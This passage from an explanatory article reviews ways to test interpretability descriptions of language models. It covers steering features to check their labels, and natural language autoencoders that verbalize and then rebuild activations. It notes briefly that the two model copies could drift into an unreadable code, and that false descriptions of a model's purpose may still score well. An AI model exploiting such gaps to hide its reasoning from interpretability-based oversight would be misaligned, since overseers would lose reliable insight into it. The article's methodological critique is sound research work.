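- A feature labeled "references to pigeons and airborne topics" changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin, and never to a pigeon.

Steering can also confirm that a label is wrong. A feature in layer 29 labeled "references to coffee" fires on the token "coff", including in "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues decreased this feature and gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, the model used words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". Two features in other layers have the same label but differ in when they fire and how they steer.

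Ronge and colleagues acknowledge that these are selected examples, so they show that steering can fail but not how often. The researchers also fixed the random seed and judged each setting by the text it produced, which is a crude measure. Suppose the push raised the probability of "tennis" from 2% to 12% while "soccer" became the most likely answer at 30%. The model would probably write about soccer, although the feature had made tennis six times as likely. A better test would measure the probabilities of tennis words directly, over many prompts and several strengths. It would also need a control in which an unrelated feature gets a push of the same strength, because any large disturbance may change which sport the model names.

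Ronge and colleagues conclude that safety work should focus less on what a feature represents and more on what changing it does. That seems right for control, because a slightly mislabeled feature with a well-measured effect is more useful for steering than one with a perfect input label and an unknown effect.

### Rebuilding an activation from its description

A newer method tests descriptions without steering. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders in 2026. These describe the model's whole internal state at one token, not a single feature. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, turns the state into a few fragments of English. A second copy, the reconstructor, reads the English and tries to rebuild the state. Training rewards the verbalizer when the rebuilt state is close to the original, and the usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

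FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt states) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean state)

Perfect rebuilding scores 1, and always guessing the mean scores 0. For three Claude models, the score was between about 0.6 and 0.8.

Šekrst and Geld argue that this score measures only whether a description identifies the state, not whether the description is true. In their example, a description links a state to apologetic words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", then adds that the model has decided to deliver bad news gently. The reconstructor may be able to recover the state from the first half alone. If so, deleting the second half wouldn't change the score. Replacing it with a false account of the state's purpose would lower the score only if the new words made the reconstructor produce a different state.

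The training objective doesn't require readable English either. The verbalizer first learns from summaries written by Claude, and a penalty keeps its style close to theirs. Without this initial training and the penalty, the two copies could develop a code that rebuilds the state perfectly but that readers couldn't understand.

The evidence partly supports the argument. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims about the input text from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, so the score depends at least partly on truth. But deleting false claims related to the text also worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones, which suggests that a false claim can raise the score if it is close to the truth. The differences were noisy, and the share of invented details didn't fall during training.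 Nobody ran this test on claims about what the model is doing, which concern Šekrst and Geld most.

Their argument is convincing for claims about purpose, though they offer no new experiments. It is weaker for descriptions of the input, because readers can compare those with the text. They suggest reporting the two kinds of claim separately and testing the second kind by editing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a description of Claude's plan to end a line of verse with "rabbit". They changed the word to "mouse", rebuilt the state from both versions, and added the difference to the model's state. Claude then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. If an edit doesn't change the rebuilt state, the reconstruction score doesn't support the edited claim.

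### When a label makes no claim about effects

A researcher who labels a feature "dates" may mean only that it fires on dates. That label can be true even if the model doesn't use the feature, so it need not pass an interchange or steering test. Liu and Deng note that their own method, setting a feature to zero, tests what the feature adds to the model's state, not what makes it fire. The right way to test such a label is to edit the text. If changing "4 July" to "4 apples" turns the feature off while changing it to "9 May" leaves it on, the edits support the label, regardless of the feature's effect on the model.

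This reply is valid only if the label's author keeps to the narrower claim. GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL described inputs. Their failure in the interchange test doesn't make them less accurate as descriptions, but it does mean that nobody should use them to choose which neurons to edit. Publishing separate input and output labels, each with its own score, would make it harder to confuse the two claims. If a feature has only an input label, its effect should be marked as untested.
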